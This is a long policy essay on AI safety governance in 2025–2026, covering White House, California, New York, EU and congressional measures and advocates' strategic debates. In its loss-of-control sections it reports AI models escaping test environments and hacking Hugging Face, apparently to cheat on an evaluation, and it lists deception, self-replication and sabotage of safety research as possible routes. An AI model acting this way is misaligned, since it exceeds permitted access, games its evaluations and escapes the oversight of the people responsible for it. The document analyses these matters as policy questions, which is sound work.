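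The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. On 3 December the task force met the six companies and announced the first deadlines, listed in full in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027.

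The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that January date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet every date by hiring people and publishing plans before anyone outside had examined a model. Even so, the dates give journalists and advocates something definite to check, which they did not have in the September text.

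### How much did events explain?

In March 2025 many of the same advocates asked the same administration for tests and audits, but it agreed only to voluntary tests. On 14 September 2026 Trump called the fear of AI a hoax, and 15 days later he signed a safety document with six companies. The advocates' arguments had not changed enough since 2025 to explain why he signed. The hacking incidents and the employees' warnings explain the timing better, and the approaching election probably added to the pressure.

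After the same attack on Hugging Face, California's attorney general went to court, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed compulsory audits, and the White House accepted promises. Existing working relationships with the people in charge explain these differences better than the attack does. Company leaders could negotiate with Trump directly, and the accord lets them choose their own auditors. Safety groups had spent two years working on state laws and were able to improve a House bill that builds on those laws.

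Advocates' preparation did yield something, but mostly in texts that Congress had not passed. The accord is the main exception, since it includes the outside evaluation that METR and others had been developing. But the companies still had the final say, because they had invited METR in and could have refused to sign.

### Congress after the election

The Democrats' victory in November changed who would write the next bills. Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* that the party takes control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, which gives it the power to subpoena companies and officials. Democrats plan to investigate AI companies, data centres and Nvidia's dealings with the Commerce Department. Subpoenas could produce evidence about companies' internal safety work without any new AI law.

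AI safety also became an issue in the contest to lead the Senate. On 19 November, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, asking for a plan they could begin on their first day. He asked for strong third-party evaluation, proposed a select committee on AI, and suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement so that AI systems cannot advance beyond human control by themselves (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

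The Future of Life Institute asked for a moratorium on self-improving AI in March 2025, and the White House ignored the request. Hickenlooper later took up the idea, but not necessarily from the institute, since Amodei had by then also proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

Van Hollen replied with a plan for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, legal liability for developers and a joint congressional committee, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (2026). The coalition's letter also called for compulsory outside checks, but Cantwell and others had been making the same demand. Schumer announced the Democrats' leadership team for the new Congress on 3 December (Senate Democratic Caucus, *Leader Schumer Announces Historic Senate Democratic Leadership Team For The 120th Congress*, 2026).

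Whether the Senate does this work in public may also matter. In 2023 Schumer, then majority leader, held many of its AI meetings in private. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call this a consequential mistake and want the new majority to work in public. Open hearings would put companies' promises on the record and help groups that cannot easily get a private meeting.

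In the House, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Neither chamber had passed a frontier safety bill by early December. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold as many as 56 Senate seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes to pass most bills. Hawley might provide one of them. Trump could still veto a bill that passed both chambers, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each.

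## Did concern about loss of control survive the reframing?

Loss of control was the easiest to drop of the concerns that safety advocates recast for opportunity-first governments. Security agencies exist to find and stop people, such as a terrorist who wants a pathogen or a spy who wants a model's weights. When a model acts against its own developer, there is no such person to find, and the developer is at once the victim, the party responsible and usually the main witness.

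Misuse and loss of control also call for different remedies. An official who fears misuse can screen DNA orders, patch software and keep models away from criminals while AI development continues at full speed. Fear of misuse can even be a reason to go faster. In August 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, predicted persistent attacks using open-source models, many of them Chinese, and concluded that defenders would need "really superior models to fend them off", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But if developers can't reliably control their models, building a more capable one makes the problem worse. The sensible response may then be to slow down, which governments that put AI opportunity first have the least reason to accept.

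### The wording of seven texts

The table compares the main plans, laws and agreements of 2025 and 2026, along with the letter 20 organisations sent to Senate leaders.

| Text | Term used | Meaning given | Duty on developers | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Neither "loss of control" nor "misalignment" | None | None | Nobody |
| EU code, safety chapter (July 2025) | "Loss of control", with misalignment as a possible cause | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Assess the risk, keep it within stated limits and report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office |
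| SB 53 (September 2025) | "Loss of control" | No separate definition, but catastrophic risk can come from a model "evading the control" of its developer or user | Publish and follow a plan that covers models getting around oversight, and report a loss of control that injures or kills someone | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, as amended (March 2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, with a shorter deadline for reports | New York's attorney general, from January 2027 |
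| Executive order (June 2026) | Neither | None | None | Nobody |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | "Alignment" | None | A voluntary promise to monitor it, fix problems and use an outside evaluator | Nobody |
| Coalition letter (September 2026) | "Loss-of-control incidents" | None | None, but it asks Congress for binding standards and audits | Nobody |

The White House's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (2025), recommends research on "AI control systems", mainly so that the armed forces can rely on AI. The word "alignment" appears only in a request that CAISI study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points".

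The White House's executive order of June 2026 deals with models' "advanced cyber capabilities". A capability test can show that a model is able to break into a bank's computer systems, but not whether it would do so without being asked, which is the concern with misalignment.

In Europe, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), drafted by experts, gives the fullest definition of loss of control. It treats this as a danger in its own right and lists deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed among the ways it could arise. Developers have to assess the danger even if no criminal or foreign government is involved.

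California's legislators also named loss of control as a danger, but weakened what companies had to do about it. Senator Wiener's summary of SB 53, published by the California State Senate in July 2025, listed "loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee then added a requirement for developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident. This was milder than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The enacted law does not require the disclosure. The committee explained in September that late amendments had also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

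*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) still lists hacking, biological attacks and "loss of control" in its findings as possible sources of catastrophe. The New York Legislature copied that sentence into the RAISE Act but left out the list. The omission has little legal effect because New York kept California's definition of an incident, but a reader of New York's findings would not learn that the law covers loss of control of AI.

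The Accord is the only one of the three White House documents that uses "alignment" in the safety researchers' sense. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the Accord's commitment to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment. The companies also promise to make sure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". According to Mascellino, they agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which might eventually give "alignment" a shared meaning.

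In a letter published by ARI, the coalition complains that companies have not been open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". It therefore asks for models to be examined before developers deploy them "both internally and externally", which goes further than the tests before public release that advocates had usually requested.

### A break-in that injures nobody

Suppose a developer is testing an unreleased model in a closed environment. The model gets onto the internet, enters another company's servers and looks for the answers to its test. Nobody is injured, and the other company spends a few weeks on repairs. In a similar incident, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an internal evaluation (Fortune, 2026).

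Under SB 53, the developer probably wouldn't have to report the break-in, because nobody was hurt and the damage fell far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. The break-in might be reportable if the model had deceived its developer, unless the developer had designed the test to provoke the deception.

If the incident did qualify, the developer would have 15 days from discovering it to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. The hacked company could also report it, but the office is required to review only developers' reports. The developer's regular summary of risks from internal use might also mention the break-in, but the developer can set any reasonable schedule for these summaries, and the public cannot see them.

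New York's law has the same gap. From 1 January 2027, developers will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours will start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it cannot wait for a long internal investigation. Developers will also need the state's agreement, which California does not require, to submit their internal risk summaries on any schedule other than every three months.

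The EU code is the most likely of the six texts to require a report. Companies that have signed it must report serious breaches of their own cybersecurity to the AI Office within five days, and the escape could count as one. But the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open. A developer could decide that a break-in that did so little damage was not serious. It could also argue that the AI Act does not cover a model it has never put on the European market.

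None of the White House documents would require a report to anyone outside the company. The Action Plan would offer the hacked company a centre for sharing threat information. The testing scheme in the June order covers only models that developers choose to submit. The order also directs prosecutors to pursue "anyone who utilizes AI" to break into a computer, but the main federal law against hacking generally applies only when a person acts knowingly or intentionally, which nobody did in this case. Several senators have since proposed civil and criminal liability for AI companies, partly to make them do more to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

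Under the Accord, the developer's own staff should notice the break-in and fix the cause, and a committee of its board should hear about it. The Accord sets no deadline, and the developer would not have to tell the government or even the company its model had hacked.

None of the six texts would automatically stop the model's training or use. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a large developer to follow its own published plan, so it would have to halt if the plan said so, and the attorney general could seek a fine if it didn't. The EU code also relies on limits that the developer sets, though a signatory must hold back a model that exceeds them. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but that helps little if the model was never on sale.

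OpenAI voluntarily stopped some of its work. The Next Web reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold, although smaller projects and customer products continued.

The laws contain no clear duty to report such a break-in. This is a serious weakness, because a failure that does little damage is a chance to learn before a worse one happens. Aviation authorities collect reports of near misses for the same reason. Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explained in 2025 that governments needed reports of incidents such as "loss of control of an agent" so that they could intervene before a catastrophe.

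### What organisations said before and after the incidents

The Future of Life Institute (2025) never dropped its concern about loss of control. In its 2025 comments to the White House, it requested an off-switch and a moratorium. The coalition letter it signed in September 2026 described the danger more directly but left out both requests. The institute may not have given them up, because a joint letter can contain only what all its signatories accept. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also signed, although his organisation wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

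Americans for Responsible Innovation said less about loss of control in 2025. Its comments to the White House dealt mostly with human adversaries. In November, it criticized SB 53 because the law "lacks verification", an argument that applies to any kind of risk. In September 2026, the group published a letter about models escaping human oversight. The difference may be partly due to audience, since the comments went to Trump's advisers and the letter went to the Senate.

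In early 2025, the Center for AI Safety's staff raised different issues with different audiences. Dan Hendrycks was writing about loss of control while Varun Krovi, of its lobbying affiliate, was promoting chip controls to a business publication. The affiliate later signed the coalition letter.

OpenAI changed the most. In August 2025 it urged California to "play to win when it comes to national security interests" and asked officials to imagine the Space Race if regulation had held back the state's aerospace industry (OpenAI, 2025). In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (15 July 2026), OpenAI's Lehane supported independent audits and incident reports. But he described the danger as "bad actors" misusing AI and did not mention that a model might act against its developer. He also warned states against "mission creep" into national security.

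The attack on Hugging Face happened later that month. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to monitor them for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. If California adopted this proposal, a break-in like the imaginary one above could become a reportable incident.

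OpenAI may have had reason to raise the subject earlier. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, some employees were worried about security while the company's public case for regulation focused on criminals and foreign rivals.

By the autumn, Anthropic was using similar language in its share prospectus, warning investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to disclose serious risks, so the warning is not advocacy. But few companies would include such a sentence without careful thought.

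These few organisations cannot represent the whole field. The Harvard Kennedy School classification of comments on the Action Plan was more systematic, but it covered a single consultation in early 2025 and cannot show how anyone's language changed. Researchers could learn more by tracking how often a larger group of organisations mentioned loss of control, misuse and China in each month of both years. They would have to separate documents by audience, because an organisation may write differently to different readers without having changed its mind.

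### Kept in reserve, or forced back by events?

Advocates who framed their work as security could say they worked on what officials would accept while they kept studying loss of control, so that definitions and trained people were ready when interest returned. The European definition dates from July 2025 and California's from that September, well before the incidents of 2026. People also moved into government. Michael Chen, who worked on the Carnegie report about SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues, now works at the California office that receives incident reports.

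Alternatively, the concern may have come back only because of the incidents. Lehane's essay and OpenAI's request to California were five weeks apart, and the attack explains the change better than any argument advocates made in between. The incidents also explain the Accord's clause about hacking. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November that risks once thought hypothetical had become "serious, documented concerns".

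The most telling evidence comes from Nathan Calvin, who worked on SB 53 for Encode, one of the bill's sponsors. According to The Next Web, he welcomed OpenAI's request because policymakers still found it novel that a model could be dangerous before release. Advocates had been making that point for years. If they had managed to explain it to officials in private while talking about China and reliability in public, officials should not have found it new in August 2026.

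Concern about loss of control survived among the advocates and in European law, but there is little sign that reframing sustained it in Washington. Officials there would not have taken it seriously without the incidents. The advocates' preparation probably affected what happened next, since the coalition could ask for internal models to be examined within weeks of learning why this was needed.

The concern that returned was also narrower than the original. OpenAI's proposed amendment covers a model that breaks into someone else's computers. It would not clearly cover a model that copied itself to another machine in its developer's own data centre, or one that secretly sabotaged research meant to make its successor safer. The Accord's promise to monitor alignment could cover both, but the companies decide what alignment means. Officials and companies found it easiest to describe loss of control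 as a kind of cyberattack, which they already knew how to discuss.

Support for slowing down grew over the same months. In July, 1,134 people in the AI industry asked Washington for a way to slow the race, and in August Lehane said a national law should include a mechanism for pausing development. In September, Amodei proposed his plan to pace the whole industry, and Altman endorsed it. None of the seven texts includes a general slowdown, and the coalition did not ask for one in its letter, written four days after Amodei's proposal.

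## Should advocates have worked with these governments or opposed them?

The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 asked for audits and binding standards but not for a slowdown. Advocates had been arguing since early 2025 about how much to ask for. Some wanted to request what a government might accept, to keep its trust. Others thought such requests were far too small, and that advocates should describe the danger plainly and fight for limits even if officials stopped consulting them.

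### The end of neutral advice

In 2023, advocates hardly had to choose between working with governments and opposing them. They explained AI to leaders such as Rishi Sunak, who knew little about it, and warned them of its risks at the same time. In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, a post written after Vance's speech in Paris, Anton Leicht argues that this method no longer works.

Politicians in 2023 admitted that they needed help to understand AI. By 2025 they knew more but also overestimated how much they knew, which made them harder to brief. Experts also no longer looked neutral, because an aide could find out with one search which side an adviser had taken on SB 1047. A conservative who might once have listened to a national security case for AI safety would now remember that Biden's officials had wanted much the same policy.

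A reader replied to Leicht by citing the American debate of the 1950s over banning nuclear tests as a precedent. Scientists who opposed the tests on moral grounds found that they had to support nuclear deterrence to influence policy. Even then, equally qualified scientists questioned whether a ban would work, and the public began to doubt that scientists were objective.

Leicht concludes that advocates need allies and political capital, like any other lobby. He looks for three sources of support and finds all of them weak:

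- **Voters** favour AI regulation when pollsters ask about it, but rarely name it among the issues they care about most.
- **Parties** had not adopted the cause. Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats and punished it for that, while Democrats showed little interest in defending it.
- **Quiet deals** between the parties work for cheap measures. Safety rules are politically expensive, because opponents can say that they slow growth or help China.

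He also warns against the temptation to rename safety as security without changing the agenda. Officials would soon ask what the difference was, and advocates would need to name something they had given up. Adding chip controls to the old agenda had not been enough.

The other is to take what Leicht calls poisoned wins, such as state laws or alliances with unions against automation and with environmentalists against data centres. He thought these would have little effect on frontier AI development and would let opponents blame the safety movement for every unpopular rule. He even suggested that advocates might distance themselves from such laws.

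His diagnosis has held up better than this advice. The state laws he considered a distraction became the basis for the FRONTIER Act, the House bill with compulsory audits. He was right that advocates could not count on a useful warning. The attack on Hugging Face was alarming enough to change the debate and did little damage, but the first serious accident might have been a catastrophe.

### What access can buy

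People who favour accommodation point out that officials choose whom to consult. Whittlestone's second path, finding measures that also serve a government's own goals, depends on being consulted. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, found in 2025 that Republican staff in Congress were waiting to learn the administration's position and were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk. If he was right, advocates who attacked the administration might have alienated staff who were still open to persuasion.

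A second argument is that partial measures build the capacity for better ones. Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode, argued in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi that a state law need not transform anything by itself, because each win sets a higher starting point for the next and gives advocates more political power. For example, a law that requires incident reports also creates an office to receive them, whose staff may later be able to tell legislators what the reports leave out.

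Advocates disagree about whether Biden's 2023 executive order was a partial measure of this kind. In a discussion under his *Shift resources to advocacy now* (2025), Green-Lowe argued that the order would have reduced the danger only slightly, because a company could have reported that its model seemed risky and still released it. He thought that real protection would have needed further laws, and that acting through a Democratic president alone had made those laws harder to pass. A reader conceded that he might be right, but replied that having to report bad test results gives a company a strong reason to improve them.

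This exchange also complicates the third argument for accommodation, that open opposition would make AI safety a partisan cause. A reader opened the discussion by observing that the cause had already become partisan to some extent, and that protest was not to blame. Advocates had offered technical proposals to the people in power, who happened to be Democrats, and Republicans then opposed what Biden had adopted. Green-Lowe proposed endorsing only bills with sponsors from both parties, which would rule out most executive orders, even from a cooperative president.

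Opposing these governments carries a partisan risk. A reader of Transformer warned that a movement built mainly on left-wing tactics and allies would polarise the issue. The reader thought advocates could also win over the populist right by speaking in its own terms about mass unemployment and the threat to human survival.

### The Center for AI Policy runs out of money

The Center for AI Policy tried to gain access to policymakers while being frank with them. It spoke openly to Congress about catastrophic risk and asked for a licensing system with independent auditors and emergency powers for the government. The center closed after Green-Lowe announced in spring 2025 that its usual donors had declined to continue funding it and that it would shut down within 30 days unless it found more money.

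*The Center for AI Policy has shut down* (Tristan Williams, 2025) is a former employee's account of the center's work. Over two years, its staff held more than 406 meetings with congressional staff. Three offices accepted the center's edits to draft bills, including wider powers for a safety office and financial independence for its officials. The center also endorsed about a dozen bills and drafted smaller ones on whistleblower protection, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models. Williams says nobody knows how much difference any of this made, but it does show that a group could talk about catastrophe and still get meetings in Washington.

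Williams attributes the closure partly to the center's own mistakes. It hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and never settled on a clear direction. Two founding members also left early. People who knew the funders told Williams that these problems mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy.

But Williams also thinks funders demanded too much of advocacy groups. Funders worried that a clumsy group would use up officials' limited time, make AI safety partisan or help pass a bad law. Research looks safer because a failed project usually wastes only money. Williams estimates that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding went to advocacy, and that the major funders employed four times as many academic researchers as advocacy experts. American tax rules widened the gap, because donors cannot deduct gifts to non-profits that can lobby without tight limits, and many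 foundations cannot give to them at all.

Green-Lowe blamed the funders' caution more directly. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the ratio should be reversed. He thought the main problem was already well understood, namely that a chief executive who releases a model too early gets much of the profit and glory while other people bear most of the harm. He compared this with cars sold without seat belts and children's pyjamas that caught fire, which manufacturers had no incentive to fix until somebody forced them to. He argued that changing such incentives would take something like a law rather than more papers.

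Green-Lowe singled out Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Muehlhauser had written in 2021 that there was no consensus on how to respond to AI, and in 2023 he named some policies that he "tentatively" thought would help. Green-Lowe thought that being tentative was indefensible by 2025, at least about the basic idea that a developer should have to consult somebody else before releasing a billion-dollar model. The person consulted could be an insurer, an auditor, a regulator or an employee protected by whistleblower law.

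*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* similarly argues that good practices already exist but nobody enforces them, because most influential people do not believe in the problem. This is persuasive for incident reports and whistleblower protection, but less so for audits, because audit methods are still unsettled, as Cotra has pointed out. A law can require audits before anyone knows how to do them well, but somebody still has to do the research.

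Funders also did not reject advocacy altogether. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* quotes Williams's own finding that Americans for Responsible Innovation had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. That group asked the Trump administration for much less than the Center for AI Policy did. Funders may have preferred its more modest requests or thought it was better run, and the closure of one organisation is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

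### More money, and the price of allies

Within a year, the shortage of money had nearly become a surplus. Anthropic gave millions to the campaign network Public First, and many employees of AI companies were about to become rich as their employers went public. In *The Flood*, written in the summer of 2026, Leicht worried that all this money would pass through a few groups with the same strategy.

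Leicht's main example was the Great American AI Act, the draft by Representatives Trahan and Obernolte that offered federal audits in return for overriding state laws. Leicht liked the draft and admitted his bias. Americans for Responsible Innovation rejected it and ran advertisements against Trahan. According to Leicht, the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety provisions. They linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

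Leicht thought the group was betting that it would get a better offer later, as the public grew more worried about AI. He thought it was also betting on keeping together the broad alliance that had defeated the moratorium on state laws in 2025, most of whose members would never trade those laws for rules on frontier models alone. He considered both bets reasonable but feared they could lead legislators who cared about AI risk, but disagreed with the alliance on other subjects, to conclude that proposing anything new would only bring hostile advertisements.

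Events soon favoured the first bet, because the FRONTIER Act that Trahan and Obernolte introduced in July was closer to what the group wanted. The advertisements may have contributed to the change, though the sponsors had also received many written comments. The second half of Leicht's worry is harder to test, because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write.

Leicht recommended that donors fund a wider range of groups, including some that Republicans would trust and some that would call for a pause. A bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate needs supporters who can explain it to very different voters. Defenders of a single large network reply that Democrats will write most technology regulation, and that no Democrat can win against unions and child-safety groups. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks millions more in funding achieves little once politicians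 have a safety message that suits their voters.

### The case for opposition

Advocates of opposition argue that if AI could kill everyone, a law that makes companies publish their plans is a very small response. Katja Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), posted on 10 November, states this view most briefly. Grace, a researcher who wants the public to understand the harm unchecked AI development could do, listed issues on which the people around her seemed to be wrong. The post scored 398 points on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers debate.

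Her first point is that stopping dangerous AI soon matters far more than avoiding too much regulation. She had noticed that sophisticated people worried a lot about getting the rules exactly right. But she argues that a bad rule usually slows AI development more than intended, which does far less harm than too little regulation. Williams's account contains one answer, which is that a bad law can also lock in the wrong system and make a good one harder to pass. For instance, requiring every developer to pass an inadequate test might slow nobody down and still persuade legislators that they had dealt with the problem.

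Second, Grace addresses the fear that a halt might become permanent, which she compares to a burning man refusing to let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. If AI is as useful as its supporters say, people will not forget about it. Nuclear power gives some reason to doubt this. Leicht mentions that political support for it fell sharply after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. American utilities ordered hardly any new reactors for about three decades. But other countries kept building them, and far more people want to use AI than ever wanted to live near a reactor.

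Her third point is that involving the public is not very dangerous. She writes that some of her colleagues seem to think of the public as a wild god that somebody might wake. Leicht had come close to that view in "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement", a September 2025 post on his blog, *Threading the Needle*. In the subtitle, he accused the field of "summoning spirits it cannot control".

Each of them can cite something that has happened since. Voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot in November 2026, which helped the wider campaign against AI companies but did not make any model safer. Violence is the more serious worry. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains how arson against an AI company and its chief executive could look like the lesser evil to a young man convinced that superintelligence will kill everyone. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages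 in a public chat run by PauseAI, which condemned the attack and all violence. But to be sure that no such person ever heard of the danger, advocates would have to stop describing it altogether, and AI executives describe it too.

Candidates took up AI in the 2026 elections because they thought it would win votes, which is fairly good evidence that outside pressure moves politicians. It does not show that voters wanted a halt, and the mass campaigns for one had drawn small crowds.

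Opponents also say that softened language misleads people. An advocate who talks to officials only about Chinese competition leaves them unprepared for a model that acts against its developer. Williams therefore wants a successor to the Center for AI Policy that would talk directly about catastrophic risk.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* takes the other side. It cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, even though advocates were talking more about extinction. The survey does not show that the message caused this large drop. People may have relaxed as they got used to chatbots. The post also concedes that ControlAI won over more than a hundred British politicians with the same message. It may work with politicians who have agreed to a half-hour briefing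 and can ask questions, but fail with people who only read a headline.

### Objections from outside the movement

James Pethokoukis, writing from the free-market right, suggested in *The political economy of AI* (2025) that human politics might be a more immediate danger than very intelligent machines. AI was becoming caught up in party struggles and great-power competition, and he interviewed Leicht about how badly that could go. On this view, even a sincere campaign of alarm could do harm by giving each side another reason to fight. David Sacks had gone much further when he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Accommodation partly addresses Pethokoukis's concern, since it tries to keep AI out of party politics, but it does not address the accusation from Sacks, whose target had praised much of the administration's plan.

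Other critics think advocates have chosen the wrong risks. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Faine Greenwood (2026) imagines a government that ignores drones hitting airliners and pays young enthusiasts to study whether superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones at people. Greenwood thinks American AI policy is much like this, because people worry about jobs, scams, data centres and violence encouraged by chatbots while the best-funded experts discuss extinction. Greenwood also says that these experts share houses and go to parties with employees of the companies they are meant to check, and that the companies use talk of doom to ask for a cartel with friendly overseers.

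Greenwood's social criticism resembles doubts others have raised about METR's independence, and it applies most strongly to advocates who rely on access to companies. The dog comparison is less fair, because by the time Greenwood published it in late September, AI agents had already escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers.

Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents authors and programmers suing AI companies over copyright, makes a narrower complaint in *Big AI to humanity* (2026). He agrees that AI systems can hack their way out of containment, and he expects alignment failures to cause trouble. But he thinks stories in which an AI then designs a supervirus mainly spread fear and don't point to any realistic policy. An advocate could accept this and still ask for substantial measures, such as audits or shutdown powers, because the case for them doesn't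 depend on any one story being true.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Much of the dispute is about whether to pursue a small but likely gain or a large but unlikely one. Suppose, for illustration, that a modest measure has a 40 per cent chance of adoption and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, while an ambitious one has a 3 per cent chance and would cut the risk by 30 points.

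Multiplying the chance by the cut gives an expected cut of 0.8 points for the modest measure and 0.9 for the ambitious one. The modest measure would have the larger expected cut if its own chance were 50 per cent, which would give 1 point, or if the ambitious measure's chance were 2.5 per cent instead of 3. No campaigner can estimate a chance that precisely. If the ambitious measure's chance were 10 per cent, ControlAI's guess for a well-funded campaign for an international ban, its expected cut would be 3 points.

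The analysis so far treats the two measures as separate, but working for one may change the chances of the other. The table also assumes that the two cuts add up if both measures pass.

| Invented case | Chance of modest measure | Chance of ambitious measure | Expected cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates pursue only the modest measure | 40% | 0% | 0.8 points |
| Advocates pursue only the ambitious measure | 0% | 3% | 0.9 points |
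| They pursue both, and neither affects the other | 40% | 3% | 1.7 points |
| Passing the modest measure doubles the ambitious one's chance | 40% | 4.2% | 2.06 points |
| Passing the modest measure ends the ambitious one's chance | 40% | 1.8% | 1.34 points |
| The ambitious campaign frightens off most of the modest measure's supporters | 10% | 3% | 1.1 points |

The fourth case is Revanur's theory that each win helps the next. In the fifth, which opponents of half-measures fear, legislators pass the modest measure and decide that they have done enough. Even then, the modest measure is worth having on these figures, because passing it brings 2 points and removes a chance of the ambitious measure worth only 0.9 points. It would do net harm only if the ambitious measure otherwise had a chance of about 7 per cent or more, so people who reject half-measures for this reason must believe the chance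 is at least that high.

Advocates of accommodation fear the last case. Even there, pursuing both measures is better than pursuing the modest one alone, but only because the ambitious one has a 3 per cent chance of success. If that chance were 1 per cent, the total would fall to 0.5 points, and advocates of accommodation would be right to pursue only the modest measure.

Among other simplifications, the model sets no limit on how much work a group can do, although a group of ten people cannot run two campaigns well, and it assumes that each measure works as promised. It still gives some support to dividing the work between organisations, which Whittlestone and Leicht both recommend for their own reasons.

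### Facts, values and honesty

Evidence could settle some of this dispute. Researchers could track whether states that pass a transparency law go on to pass stronger ones, or whether legislators lose interest. They could show different messages to randomly chosen voters of both parties and measure what each group supports a month later. Republican votes on the FRONTIER Act would be a better guide to the party's attitude than impressions of its staff. The size of the risk is also a question of fact, though nobody has a good way to measure it.

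Grace calls it an "obvious pragmatic fact" that too little regulation is the greater danger, but this is partly a judgement about values. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand, and expects AI to speed up cures for common diseases, could think a ten-year halt would delay those cures too long to be justified. Another person with the same estimates might refuse to take even that chance with everyone's life, and more research on AI would not settle their disagreement.

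A misleading argument might work, so whether an argument is honest is a separate question from whether it is effective. Both camps have chosen their words to suit their listeners. The Center for AI Policy, which spoke frankly about extinction, also held briefings for congressional staff on education and jobs and published a report on misinformation and music. Whittlestone's condition, that the benefit an advocate promises must be real, permits much of this. An official who supports chip tracking to keep chips from China gets what the advocate promised, even if the advocate cares more about loss of control. But a voter who saw only the advertisement with the candlelight vigil would not have learned that the draft it attacked would have required AI companies to hire outside auditors.
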